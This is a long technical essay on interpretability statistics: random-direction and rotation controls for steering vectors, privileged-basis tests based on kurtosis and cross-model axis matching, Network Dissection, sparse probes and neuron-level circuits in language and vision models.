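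Earlier work compared pushing GPT-2's activations towards other real activations with pushing them towards random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that a push from $x$ towards $y$ goes along $y-x$, so it also removes some of $x$. By the calculation above, the push has a cosine of about −0.71 with $x$ if $x$ and $y$ are unrelated and equally long. Pushing along an SAE direction doesn't normally remove $x$, so it isn't comparable with these baselines.

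Pushes along the difference between two other vectors, either both real activations or both random vectors with matching covariance, changed the output less than pushes along $y-x$. The gap in effect between real and random vectors also became minimal, so most of the earlier finding probably came from subtracting $x$.

The new baseline affected two findings about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had changed GPT-2's output far more than a random error of the same size, which puzzled other researchers. Random errors with matching covariance had an effect much closer to the SAE's, though this varied between layers. SAE directions had also seemed important to the model because they had a larger effect than ordinary random directions. Compared with the new baseline, some still had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents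 it used at once.

### Matching the disturbance and the procedure

Luo and colleagues ran a stricter test of steering, using a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They computed the vector with Contrastive Activation Addition, averaging the differences in activations between 128 pairs of contrasting examples.

Instead of matching lengths, they adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently, so equal length can give the real vector an unfair advantage. The real vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

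| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same procedure, with the sign of each pair's difference random | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 |

Even among ordinary random directions, one in twenty had more than half the real vector's effect at equal disturbance. The real vector beat the first two kinds of direction at the 0.01 level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, but narrowly missed that level against the random-sign directions, with a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016.

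The random-sign control, which is equivalent to swapping the labels within pairs, can be too strict. Suppose all 128 differences were the same vector. Flipping their signs at random would make most of them cancel, and scaling the remainder back up would give either the original vector or its exact negative. The real vector would then tie with about half of its controls, so even a perfect steering vector would have a p-value of about 0.5. Without rescaling, the control would typically be only 9% as long as the real vector, which would make it too easy to beat.

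Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this. A quarter of the random-sign directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The near miss is weak evidence against the steering vector because those four controls were largely copies of it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines next to the p-value, which takes no extra runs of the model. In simulations covering 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine was at least 0.44.

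The spread of these controls' effects is much more informative than their average, as with the random probe directions in the first section. When steering is weak, the average is close to zero whatever the real vector represents.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied similar controls to seven behaviours in four models. Contrastive Activation Addition substantially outperformed random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched by their effect on unrelated prompts. This is broader evidence than a test of one vector in one model. But Raj ran the controls at the layer and strength he had already chosen for the real vector, which gives that vector an advantage. A stricter comparison would also choose the best layer and strength for each control.

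Shuffling labels can also make a control too easy to beat, depending on how the researcher fits the direction. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. With shuffled labels, a difference of means typically has components in the ratio 10 to 1, so it lies almost entirely along the high-variance axis. Least squares divides each component by the variance along its axis, which changes the ratio to 1 to 10. Removing the difference-of-means direction removes about 98% of the variance, while removing the least-squares direction removes only about 2%. A random direction would remove half on average, so shuffled labels combined with least squares give an even easier control.

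### Choosing what to hold fixed

| Comparison direction | What it matches | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Size of a steering push; nothing in an ablation | The model responds more strongly to most directions found in real data |
| Random, equal effect on unrelated prompts | General disturbance | The direction represents a related concept |
| Random, same covariance as the activations | Overall pattern of variance | The tested direction has unusually high variance |
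| Random, equal variance | Amount that an ablation removes | The direction represents a related concept |
| Same procedure, shuffled labels | Examples and fitting method | The labels track something other than the concept |
| Same procedure, another concept | Fitting method, and having a real meaning | The comparison concept is too different to share the likely confounder |

The last row usually provides the most relevant comparison for showing that a direction represents one particular concept. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) includes this comparison in a three-part test. For example, a "Paris" direction must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. A direction that only represented "large city" would probably pass the random control but fail the comparison with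 Tokyo, because it would make both sets of words more likely.

A control can also use the same part of activation space as the original intervention and change only where the activations are moved. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences of letters from a process with hidden states. They fitted a map from the probabilities of those states, given the letters so far, to the models' activations. Moving the activations to match a different set of probabilities generally shifted the predictions towards what those probabilities imply. As a control, they used the same map to move the activations to match a random set of probabilities, and the predictions did not shift towards the original target. This rules out the explanation that any change in that part of the space would have produced the target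 predictions. A control using an ordinary random direction could not have tested that explanation.

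## Comparing the residual stream's own coordinates with rotated ones

A random direction can serve as a control for a single chosen direction. To test all of a layer's native coordinates together, a researcher can rotate the coordinate system and see whether some measurement changes. A retrained probe's accuracy is useless for this test because rotation cannot change it, but many other measurements depend on the axes.

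### A test that can fail

The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic whose value depends on the axes.
2. Compute it from the activations in native coordinates.
3. Multiply every activation vector by one Haar-random rotation and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 with many rotations and see where the native value falls among the rotated ones.

If the native axes are arbitrary, they are in effect one more random rotation, and their value should look like the values from the other rotations. If the native value is higher than all 99 values from random rotations, the p-value from the first section is 1/100.

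In the film-review example, the activation vectors were (5, 0) and (0, 5). One suitable statistic is the share of a vector's squared length that comes from its largest coordinate. This share is 1 in native coordinates and 0.64 after the rotation to (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Its average over all rotations of the plane is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 0.82. If the network had stored the reviews as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the native value would have been 0.64, and the test would not have indicated special axes.

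Two dimensions are too few for a real test, because one random rotation in nine leaves each axis within 5 degrees of an original axis. With hundreds of dimensions, this practically never happens.

*Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (2025) applies the recipe to small networks. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each hidden neuron responds to a small change in each input. The determinants of square blocks of this table are large when a group of inputs acts on a specific group of hidden neurons. The paper compares the largest determinants before and after random rotations. In a check on artificial tables with known answers, rotation shrank the largest determinants of a perfectly aligned table but had little effect on tables of uniform or Gaussian random numbers. Among the networks, XOR models stood out from the linear and random ones as the blocks grew.

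Theory does not determine how this comparison will turn out for the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can match exactly up to a change of basis even though no native residual coordinate of one matches a native coordinate of the other. The proof covers an idealised class of networks in which every invertible change of the residual basis gives another valid network. The residual stream therefore need not have special axes, but training could still produce them.

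### Why the kurtosis should be 3

Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis as their statistic. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and ignoring the average of the coordinates, which is usually small, it is

$$K(x)=\frac{d\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

It equals 1 if all coordinates have the same size and $d$ if only one of them is not zero.

Elhage and colleagues assume that, without a privileged basis, each feature has a random direction. One way to draw a random direction is to sample every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescale the result. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the vector's coordinates should look like a sample from a Gaussian. The average fourth power of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so its kurtosis is 3.

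For rotated activations, the result doesn't depend on any assumption about features. A Haar-random rotation gives $x$ a uniformly random direction $u$. A vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussians also has a uniformly random direction, and its length is independent of that direction, so

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^4]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^4\big]\;\mathbb{E}[u_i^4]$$

The left side is 3 and $\mathbb{E}[\|z\|^4]$ is $d(d+2)$, so $\mathbb{E}[u_i^4]=3/(d(d+2))$. Therefore

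$$\mathbb{E}[K]=d\cdot d\cdot\frac{3}{d(d+2)}=\frac{3d}{d+2}$$

After a random rotation, an activation vector with 1,280 coordinates has an expected kurtosis of 2.995, and the value for a single token typically differs from this by about 0.14. Because this holds for any activation vector, the value of almost exactly 3 that Elhage and colleagues measured after rotation confirms only that the code works. The much higher kurtosis in native coordinates is the evidence about the network.

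Their model had 200 million parameters. They began with a cruder measurement from Tim Dettmers, who had noticed that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted any value larger than 6 in magnitude as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced at least one outlier, and the number grew in later layers. If the axes were arbitrary, a feature of size 20 would usually contribute only about 0.6 to each coordinate. Unlike this count, kurtosis doesn't require choosing a threshold.

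A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but Elhage and colleagues warn that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because feature strengths could themselves be Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most inputs.

Suppose every unit had its own meaning and the units' activations were independent Gaussians with equal variance. Rotating the activations would not change their distribution, so no statistic computed from them alone could identify the meaningful axes. To find these axes, a researcher would need to compare the activations with something outside the network.

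### High kurtosis without meaning

A few extreme coordinates can also produce a high kurtosis by themselves. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are standard Gaussian noise and the last one always has the value 20. The kurtosis is then about 74:

$$K\approx\frac{(1279\times3+20^4)/1280}{\big((1279+20^2)/1280\big)^2}\approx74$$

The last coordinate has the same value for every token, so it carries no information about the text. The other 1,279 axes are no better than random ones. The test correctly shows that the native axes are unusual, but this doesn't justify interpreting individual units.

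Subtracting each unit's average over tokens would remove constant offsets like this one. Recomputing the kurtosis without the largest coordinates would show whether the rest are still heavy-tailed. If the kurtosis falls to 3, the privileged basis consists of a few outliers.

### Do separately trained models share axes?

Comparing two models can provide the outside comparison that kurtosis lacks. If units in two separately trained models respond to the same sentences, and rotated axes match less well, then something about the native axes recurs. *Soft Matching Distance* calls this the convergent basis hypothesis. The rival arbitrary basis hypothesis is that networks learn similar spaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes. The paper reports that native axes matched better than chance in experiments on vision networks.

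The most thorough test on language models comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three of these were Mamba models, which are not transformers. They ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged the residual-stream activations over each sentence. To compare two models, they then:

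1. took each unit of the target model and found the source unit whose activations correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences;
2. kept these pairs and measured their correlations on sentences not used for matching;
3. averaged the correlations over all target units;
4. repeated the whole procedure after rotating the source model's activations, using ten random rotations.

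The separate sentences matter because each target unit has so many candidates. If a source model's 768 units were pure noise, the best of them would still correlate at about 0.17 with a given target unit over 376 sentences. On new sentences, that unit's correlation would average zero.

Across 12 pairs of models, each including Pythia-160M, the average score was 0.27 in native coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The native axes did better in every pair, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for models from different families. The advantage is therefore not limited to models with the same architecture.

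The matching score is 0.27, and more than 90% of it remains after a random rotation. Models trained on language share strong patterns of variation, and almost any axis picks up part of them. The score alone would be poor evidence for shared axes, so the rotated comparison is necessary.

The paper's p-value for the 12 pairs is 0.0005, the smallest its test can give with 12 comparisons. However, the pairs are not independent, because Pythia-160M appears in all of them.

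De Varda and colleagues also report a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. They rotated the axes by eleven amounts, from none to a full random rotation, and tested whether the score fell steadily. The intermediate rotations lie on continuous paths between the native axes and the same ten random sets of axes, so the eleven scores are closely related. Almost any difference between the unrotated and fully rotated scores would produce a steady fall. The better evidence is that models from different families all changed in the same direction.

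### The scale of each unit

Comparing units by correlation removes one of the problems with kurtosis, because multiplying a unit by 20 or adding 20 to it doesn't change its correlations. Large units can still affect the rotated comparison.

Suppose two models share two independent units, A with a standard deviation of 10 and B with a standard deviation of 1. In native coordinates, both units match perfectly and the score is 1. Rotating one model's axes by 45 degrees produces two new axes that both consist almost entirely of A. They have correlations of 0.995 with A and 0.10 with B, which average to a score of 0.55. If A and B had equal variance, all the correlations would be 0.71, and so would the score. Unequal variances therefore make rotation look more damaging, although the units are equally meaningful in both cases.

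Standardising each unit before rotating prevents this. De Varda and colleagues standardised each column of activations. They describe this step before the rotations in their supplement, but don't explicitly say that they did it first.

In most of the models the paper studied, the first token of a sentence and a final punctuation mark or special token had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than those of other tokens. Including these tokens inflated the advantage of native axes, so the paper left them out.

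### Brain scans and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues used the same method to compare the models with people. In two earlier experiments, participants had read the 627 sentences in an MRI scanner. For each small volume of brain tissue, or voxel, the researchers found the best-matching unit and tested it on held-out passages. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

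The scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. The paper used only the 20% of language-selective voxels that responded most consistently, but even in these voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131. Using all the language-selective voxels gave the same pattern with lower scores.

The native units' advantage in the second experiment became marginal when the researchers required correlations to be positive. They attribute this to the largest GPT-2 model, in whose late layers all units respond with the same sign to one shared pattern. A rotated axis can respond to that pattern with either sign, so under this requirement it can match voxels that no native unit can. The main analysis avoids this problem by also allowing negative correlations.

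Finally, they replaced the brain with linguistic properties. Three tests contrast an acceptable form with an unacceptable one, and two use people's ratings of words. For each property, the table gives the average advantage of native over rotated axes, the number of models in which it was positive, and the score after a rotation fitted to match the property:

| Property | Native minus random | Models with an advantage | Score with fitted rotation |
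|---|---|---|---|
| Endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical acceptability (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Ratings of sight, sound, touch and other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

These results are more direct evidence about meaning than a match between two models is, because two models could share units that correspond to no property a person would recognise. The advantages are small, at 2% to 9% of the score with a fitted rotation. The average advantage was positive for all eight comparisons (one with other models, two with brains and five with properties) at each of four depths, and significant in 28 of the 32 cases.

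### How demanding is the best possible rotation?

De Varda and colleagues found the fitted rotations in the table by starting from the native axes and adjusting them by gradient descent to improve the matches. The fitted axes did better than the native axes for all 12 models on every comparison. They conclude that the native coordinates are "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but well short of the best ones.

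The fitted axes scored higher every time, which is unsurprising because the search began at the native axes and kept the version that scored best on separate validation data. The size of the gap is more informative, but for linguistic properties it holds native units to a very high standard. To match one property, a rotation only has to turn one axis towards the direction that predicts it best, which is also the direction a linear probe is trained to find. A native unit could equal that score only if it captured everything the whole layer linearly encodes about the property. If the best native unit falls short, other units also hold useful information, but that unit may still be highly informative.

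The paper also fitted one rotation for all the properties together, and the scores changed by at most 0.015. This rules out the concern that the best axes for one property would be bad for another. However, the properties comprise only 23 targets, and each model has at least 768 axes. One rotation can give each property its own axis if the best directions for different properties are nearly at right angles, as directions in so many dimensions often are.

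For brain data, the native axes scored closer to the fitted ones. Across all language voxels, the scores for random, native and fitted axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. Both native scores were about a third of the way from the random score to the fitted one.

### An informative test from a ridge probe

Refitting a ridge probe on rotated data rotates its weights but doesn't change its predictions, so we can use the distribution of its weights, but not its predictions, to test whether the native axes are special.

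De Varda and colleagues fitted ridge probes for the linguistic properties and measured the kurtosis of the weights. They standardised each unit first so that its scale would not affect its weight. In every model, the kurtosis was higher in native coordinates than in the random rotations, so the probes relied more heavily on a few native units than on a few rotated axes.

The paper describes this as the model reading each feature from a few units. But the weights come from the researchers' probes, and the model's later layers may use the information differently. Most units can also still contribute a little when the kurtosis is high. The largest tenth of the weights account for about 44% of the sum of squared weights if the weights are Gaussian (kurtosis 3), and about 60% if they follow a Laplace distribution (kurtosis 6).

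### What training adds

De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training to find out when the preference for native axes appears. The models in each pair had the same number of parameters, between 14 million and 410 million, but were trained with different random seeds and data orders.

Before training, the advantage of native axes averaged 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero. By the end of training it averaged 0.014, and it had increased at all five sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

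A value near zero is expected before training. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians, rotating the residual stream gives an equally likely set of weights, apart from minor effects of steps such as layer normalisation. The untrained comparison is still useful because a scoring method biased towards native axes would have shown an advantage for them even before training.

The later increase does not simply follow the models' overall similarity. In the larger models, the matching scores for both native and rotated axes rose early in training, fell and then partly recovered, while the gap between them grew slowly. A similarity measure that rotation cannot affect followed yet another course, rising throughout training in the two largest models. Experiments that rotate the network itself address the separate question of why training favours the native axes.

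### Vision, hearing and the brain

The matching method comes from research on vision and hearing. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from several brain systems, along with networks trained on images or sounds. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The networks had no information about what a face or a place means to people, so consistent axes can arise without that information.

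Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring that later stages require and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Measures of axis alignment can distinguish between models of the brain that standard similarity measures rate about equally.

De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes are much closer to the best possible rotation in sensory cortex and vision networks than in language models. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve many purposes, from grammar to reasoning.

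The type of unit may be another reason. Convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, whereas the residual stream of a language model has no such step. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether nonlinearities make privileged axes useful by training image classifiers to match or avoid the axes of a reference network. Comparing vision networks with the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the effect of language from that of the nonlinearity.

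### Rotated or merely relabelled?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* seems to contradict the finding that models share axes. At seven places in the residual stream, it fits the rotation that best aligns one Pythia-70m model with each of eight others trained from different seeds. It concludes that the models' bases are "uniform random orthogonal samples". If that were exactly true, each unit of one model would correspond to a random direction in another, and native axes would match no better than rotated ones.

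A fitted rotation alone can't show whether the residual stream's native axes are meaningful, because reordering the units is also an orthogonal transformation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which aligns separately trained transformers, uses a rotation for the residual stream but only a reordering for the MLP neurons in each layer. A rotation $R$ fitted to the residual stream could mix all the units, or it could merely match them one to one, for example unit 17 in one model with unit 403 in the other. In that case, the native axes would be as meaningful as possible.

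The paper's first piece of evidence is the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix. For any orthogonal matrix,

$$\|R-I\|_F=\sqrt{2d-2\operatorname{tr}R}$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}R$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a Haar-random rotation averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so with 512 dimensions the distance is about $\sqrt{1024}=32.00$, give or take 0.03. The measured distances averaged 31.99, and the middle 80% lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

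A random relabelling $P$ gives almost the same result. Its trace is the number of units that keep their place, which averages 1, so its distance from the identity is typically $\sqrt{1022}=31.97$. This distance can't exceed 32.00, so distances of 32.03 rule out pure relabelling. But if some matching units also have opposite signs, the trace can be negative and the distance can reach 32.03. The distance therefore can't distinguish a Haar-random rotation from a relabelling with sign changes.

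The second piece of evidence is that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around the unit circle as evenly as those of a Haar-random rotation, but they would also be spread almost evenly if $R$ only relabelled the units. A cycle in which 300 units exchange places contributes 300 equally spaced eigenvalues, and a random relabelling of 512 units consists of about seven cycles, most of them covering many units.

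The paper compared 28,672 measured eigenvalues with 5,120 simulated ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027, with a p-value of 1.000. Random relabellings would give a gap of roughly 0.01, but only a gap of about 0.02 or more would be significant at the 5% level, so the test would not have rejected relabelling either. The small measured gap hints at something more uniform than a relabelling, but the p-value doesn't establish this.

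Both statistics fail the first step of the recipe because they do not depend on the axes. Rotating both models' activations by the same matrix $Q$ changes the fitted rotation from $R$ to $Q^\top RQ$, which has the same eigenvalues and the same distance from the identity. So for every relabelling, some rotations that mix all the units give identical results on both tests.

An SAE's failure to transfer between models can't distinguish between the two explanations either. An SAE trained on one model depends on each kind of information being in a particular unit, so reordering the units would make it fail too.

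*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports one statistic that depends on the axes, the distance between $R$ and the nearest relabelling. This distance would be 0 if the models differed only in the order of their units, about 22.6 if half the units also had the opposite sign, and about 28 if only a tenth of the units matched exactly and the rest were random. The measured distance was 29.6, which is good evidence that the fitted rotations mix the axes.

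The measured distance of 29.6 is not evidence that the fitted rotations are exactly Haar-random. The paper attributes the difference between 29.6 and 32.0 to choosing the best of many relabellings, which explains most of it. In a Haar-random matrix with 512 dimensions, the largest entry in a row averages about 0.135. Even a relabelling that picked the largest entry in every row would be at a distance of about 29.8, slightly more than the measured value. The fitted rotations may therefore be slightly more aligned with the axes than Haar-random ones, or the paper's matching may have allowed sign changes, which would lower the limit to 29.6. Applying the same procedure to simulated Haar-random matrices would show which explanation is correct.

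The fitting procedure can also make a relationship look more random than it is. It returns an orthogonal matrix for any two sets of activations, and if both sets are unrelated isotropic Gaussian noise, the matrix is Haar-random. Noise also strongly affects the fit in directions with little shared variation, so these directions can add randomness to $R$ even if some units correspond.

Successful reconstruction after the rotation also does not prove that the features correspond. In the paper's smaller transformer, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, compared with about 98% to 99% for another model's activations after rotation. Aligning the overall pattern of variance would therefore be almost enough to produce this reconstruction. Comparing when individual SAE latents were active gives stronger evidence. In Pythia-70m,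 the average correlation between models was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

The two papers are compatible if separately trained models differ by a nearly random rotation with a weak preference for matching units. The kurtosis of the rows of $R$ would be a sensitive test of this. It averages about 3 for a Haar-random rotation and is 512 for a relabelling. A row with one entry of 0.3 and random values elsewhere has a kurtosis of about 6.6. If one row in ten were like this, the average would rise to about 3.35, far outside the variation expected by chance, while the distance to the nearest relabelling would shrink by only about 1%.

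## Comparing individual neurons with random directions

In the residual stream, the native coordinates did only slightly better than rotated ones. MLP neurons are a stronger candidate for a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Their axes therefore matter to the computation by design, but whether each neuron has a single meaning is an empirical question. Researchers have compared neurons with random directions since 2013, but the first comparison had little chance of favouring the neurons.

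### What the nonlinearity guarantees

An MLP layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$ to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. Suppose we insert a rotation $R$ before the nonlinearity and undo it afterwards:

$$W_{\text{out}}\,R^\top\sigma(R\,W_{\text{in}}x)$$

Without the nonlinearity $\sigma$, the two rotations would cancel. But ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). With ReLU, the only rotations that always cancel are those that reorder the neurons.

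This is true of an untrained layer too. In a ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases, about half the neurons output zero for any input, and the kurtosis formula from the previous section gives about 6. If the layer also multiplies each ReLU output by a second random number, as gated layers in many recent models roughly do, the kurtosis is about 18. After a random rotation, it is 3 in both cases. High kurtosis was informative about the residual stream because nothing in the architecture required it, but MLP neurons would show it even without training. A test of whether neurons are meaningful therefore has to compare them with something outside the network, such as labelled concepts.

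### Judging directions by their top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, examined the common practice of interpreting a neuron by finding the images that activate it most. They also searched for the images $x$ whose activation vectors in a layer had the largest dot product with a random direction $v$. They used AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, and a network trained on handwritten digits.

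The top images for random directions shared visible properties, as those for single units did. One random direction seemed to respond to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual units, holds the semantic information. They showed example images but gave no scores or counts.

If the network groups similar images together, the highest-scoring images along almost any direction will look alike. Suppose the ten digits form ten clusters of 1,000 images each, and along a random direction the cluster centres vary three times as much as the images within a cluster. The highest centre is then typically 1.6 within-cluster standard deviations above the next. The ten highest-scoring images would usually all show the same digit, and a viewer could easily find a stroke they share.

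The experiment therefore shows that coherent top images are poor evidence that a unit is special. It doesn't establish that units are no better than random directions, because the random directions would have looked coherent whether or not the units had single meanings. In the terms of the first section, this control nearly always succeeds, so it makes every claim about units seem poorly supported.

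### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a score. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then tested each unit of a vision network as a detector for every concept:

1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all image positions.
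2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit is above that threshold.
3. Divide the number of pixels in both the marked regions and the concept by the number in either, across the whole dataset. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Count the unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect. A unit needs only a small overlap with a concept to count as detecting it. For example, if a unit marks 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,000 and 60 pixels overlap, the intersection over union (IoU) is 60/1,440, or 0.042, which is enough to count.

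Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the original units. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts the axes detected but not how many. They also rotated the axes part of the way, and the number of concepts detected fell as the rotation grew.

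Unlike the comparison of top images, this test could have come out either way. The software scored native and rotated axes by the same rule and used the whole dataset, so a direction could not score well from a few extreme images alone. Each direction also had its own threshold, so rotated axes weren't penalised for being active more often.

The 80% figure measures the drop in the number of distinct concepts detected, not how much meaning each axis lost. An axis whose IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 drops out of the count, and several rotated axes that detect the same concept count only once. The result shows that the native axes match many more of these labelled concepts than the rotated axes do. It doesn't show that each unit responds to only one concept, because the method keeps only the best match for each unit.

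An extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and the other on objects. The number of detectors fell in both. One rotated axis in the study illustrates the problem with the 2013 experiment. Its top images made it look like a consistent detector of heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

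The same study retrained the network's upper layers on rotated activations and, separately, on unrotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with rotated activations and to 51.9% with unrotated ones. Near-equal results were predictable because the first retrained layer was fully connected, and such a layer learns equally well from rotated inputs under the conditions given in the section on rotation. The study used the result to argue that a network can be equally accurate with far fewer interpretable units, which is correct but already followed from the algebra.

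### Probes limited to a few neurons

Network Dissection needs images in which people have marked concepts. For language models, researchers can instead restrict a probe to $k$ neurons, so it can't make up for a rotation by combining all the axes.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent neurons with equal variance, and a property shifts one of them by three standard deviations. After a random rotation, that shift is spread over all the axes. The best one carries about 6% of it, and the best 50 together carry about 31%. The highest possible accuracies are then:

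| Neurons the probe may use | Native axes | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 54% |
| 50 | 93% | 68% |
| 4,096 | 93% | 93% |

If the property had been spread across many neurons from the start, the native column would look like the rotated one. The comparison is informative in the first two rows but not in the last.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, used sparse probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models. In middle layers, some contextual features seemed to have dedicated neurons. In early layers, many features were spread over small groups of neurons that each also responded to other things.

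A neuron that works well as a probe for one feature also doesn't necessarily have only one meaning. Suppose a neuron is active only on two unrelated features, equally strongly on each, and each feature is present in 1% of tokens and never together with the other. The neuron detects the first feature with an AUROC of 0.995, because it is inactive on nearly all tokens without that feature. But half of the tokens that activate it have the second feature instead.

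### Neurons that recur across models

Researchers can also match MLP neurons between separately trained models, as they did with residual-stream units. Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using models trained from five random seeds and 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another model, then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly rotating that model's neurons:

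$$\text{excess}_i=\max_j\rho(i,j)-\max_j\rho(i,j^{\text{rotated}})$$

They averaged this over the other models and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified.

The excess would be near zero if one strong pattern, such as position in the text, dominated every neuron in a layer. If instead a neuron had an exact twin among 3,072 otherwise independent neurons of equal variance, the native correlation would be 1 and the best rotated correlation about 0.07.

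This method identifies particular neurons with a large advantage, whereas the residual stream showed only a small average one. That is stronger evidence about those neurons, but it leaves at least 95% of neurons unexplained. The rest could still have clear meanings. For example, one model might use a single neuron for all legal text while another uses separate neurons for contracts and court rulings.

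### Measuring circuits before the down-projection

Researchers also study circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Most recent work has built circuits from SAE latents in the belief that circuits of neurons would be too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this belief partly to a choice of coordinates.

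Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. A matrix called the down-projection turns their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated those 4,096 numbers as neurons. But each is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, so these comparisons tested residual-stream coordinates instead of neurons.

Arora and colleagues used a benchmark of subject–verb agreement, in which a model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They scored each component's influence on this choice and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced every other component's activation with its average and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They also replaced only the circuit's activations, which should remove the preference.

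Circuits built from activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those built from its outputs. Circuits of SAE latents were somewhat smaller still. RelP, a different scoring method, closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Two Gemma models also needed far fewer neurons when the researchers measured activations before the down-projection.

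The comparisons cover MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAE latents, but not randomly rotated neurons. MLP outputs are a poor substitute, because they differ from neurons in number as well as in basis. The rotated test would be easy to add and could fail. RelP multiplies the change in each neuron's activation between two contrasting sentences, $\Delta h_i$, by a gradient $g_i$. The scores have the same total in any rotated coordinates:

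$$\sum_i\Delta h_i\,g_i=\Delta h\cdot g=(R\,\Delta h)\cdot(R\,g)$$

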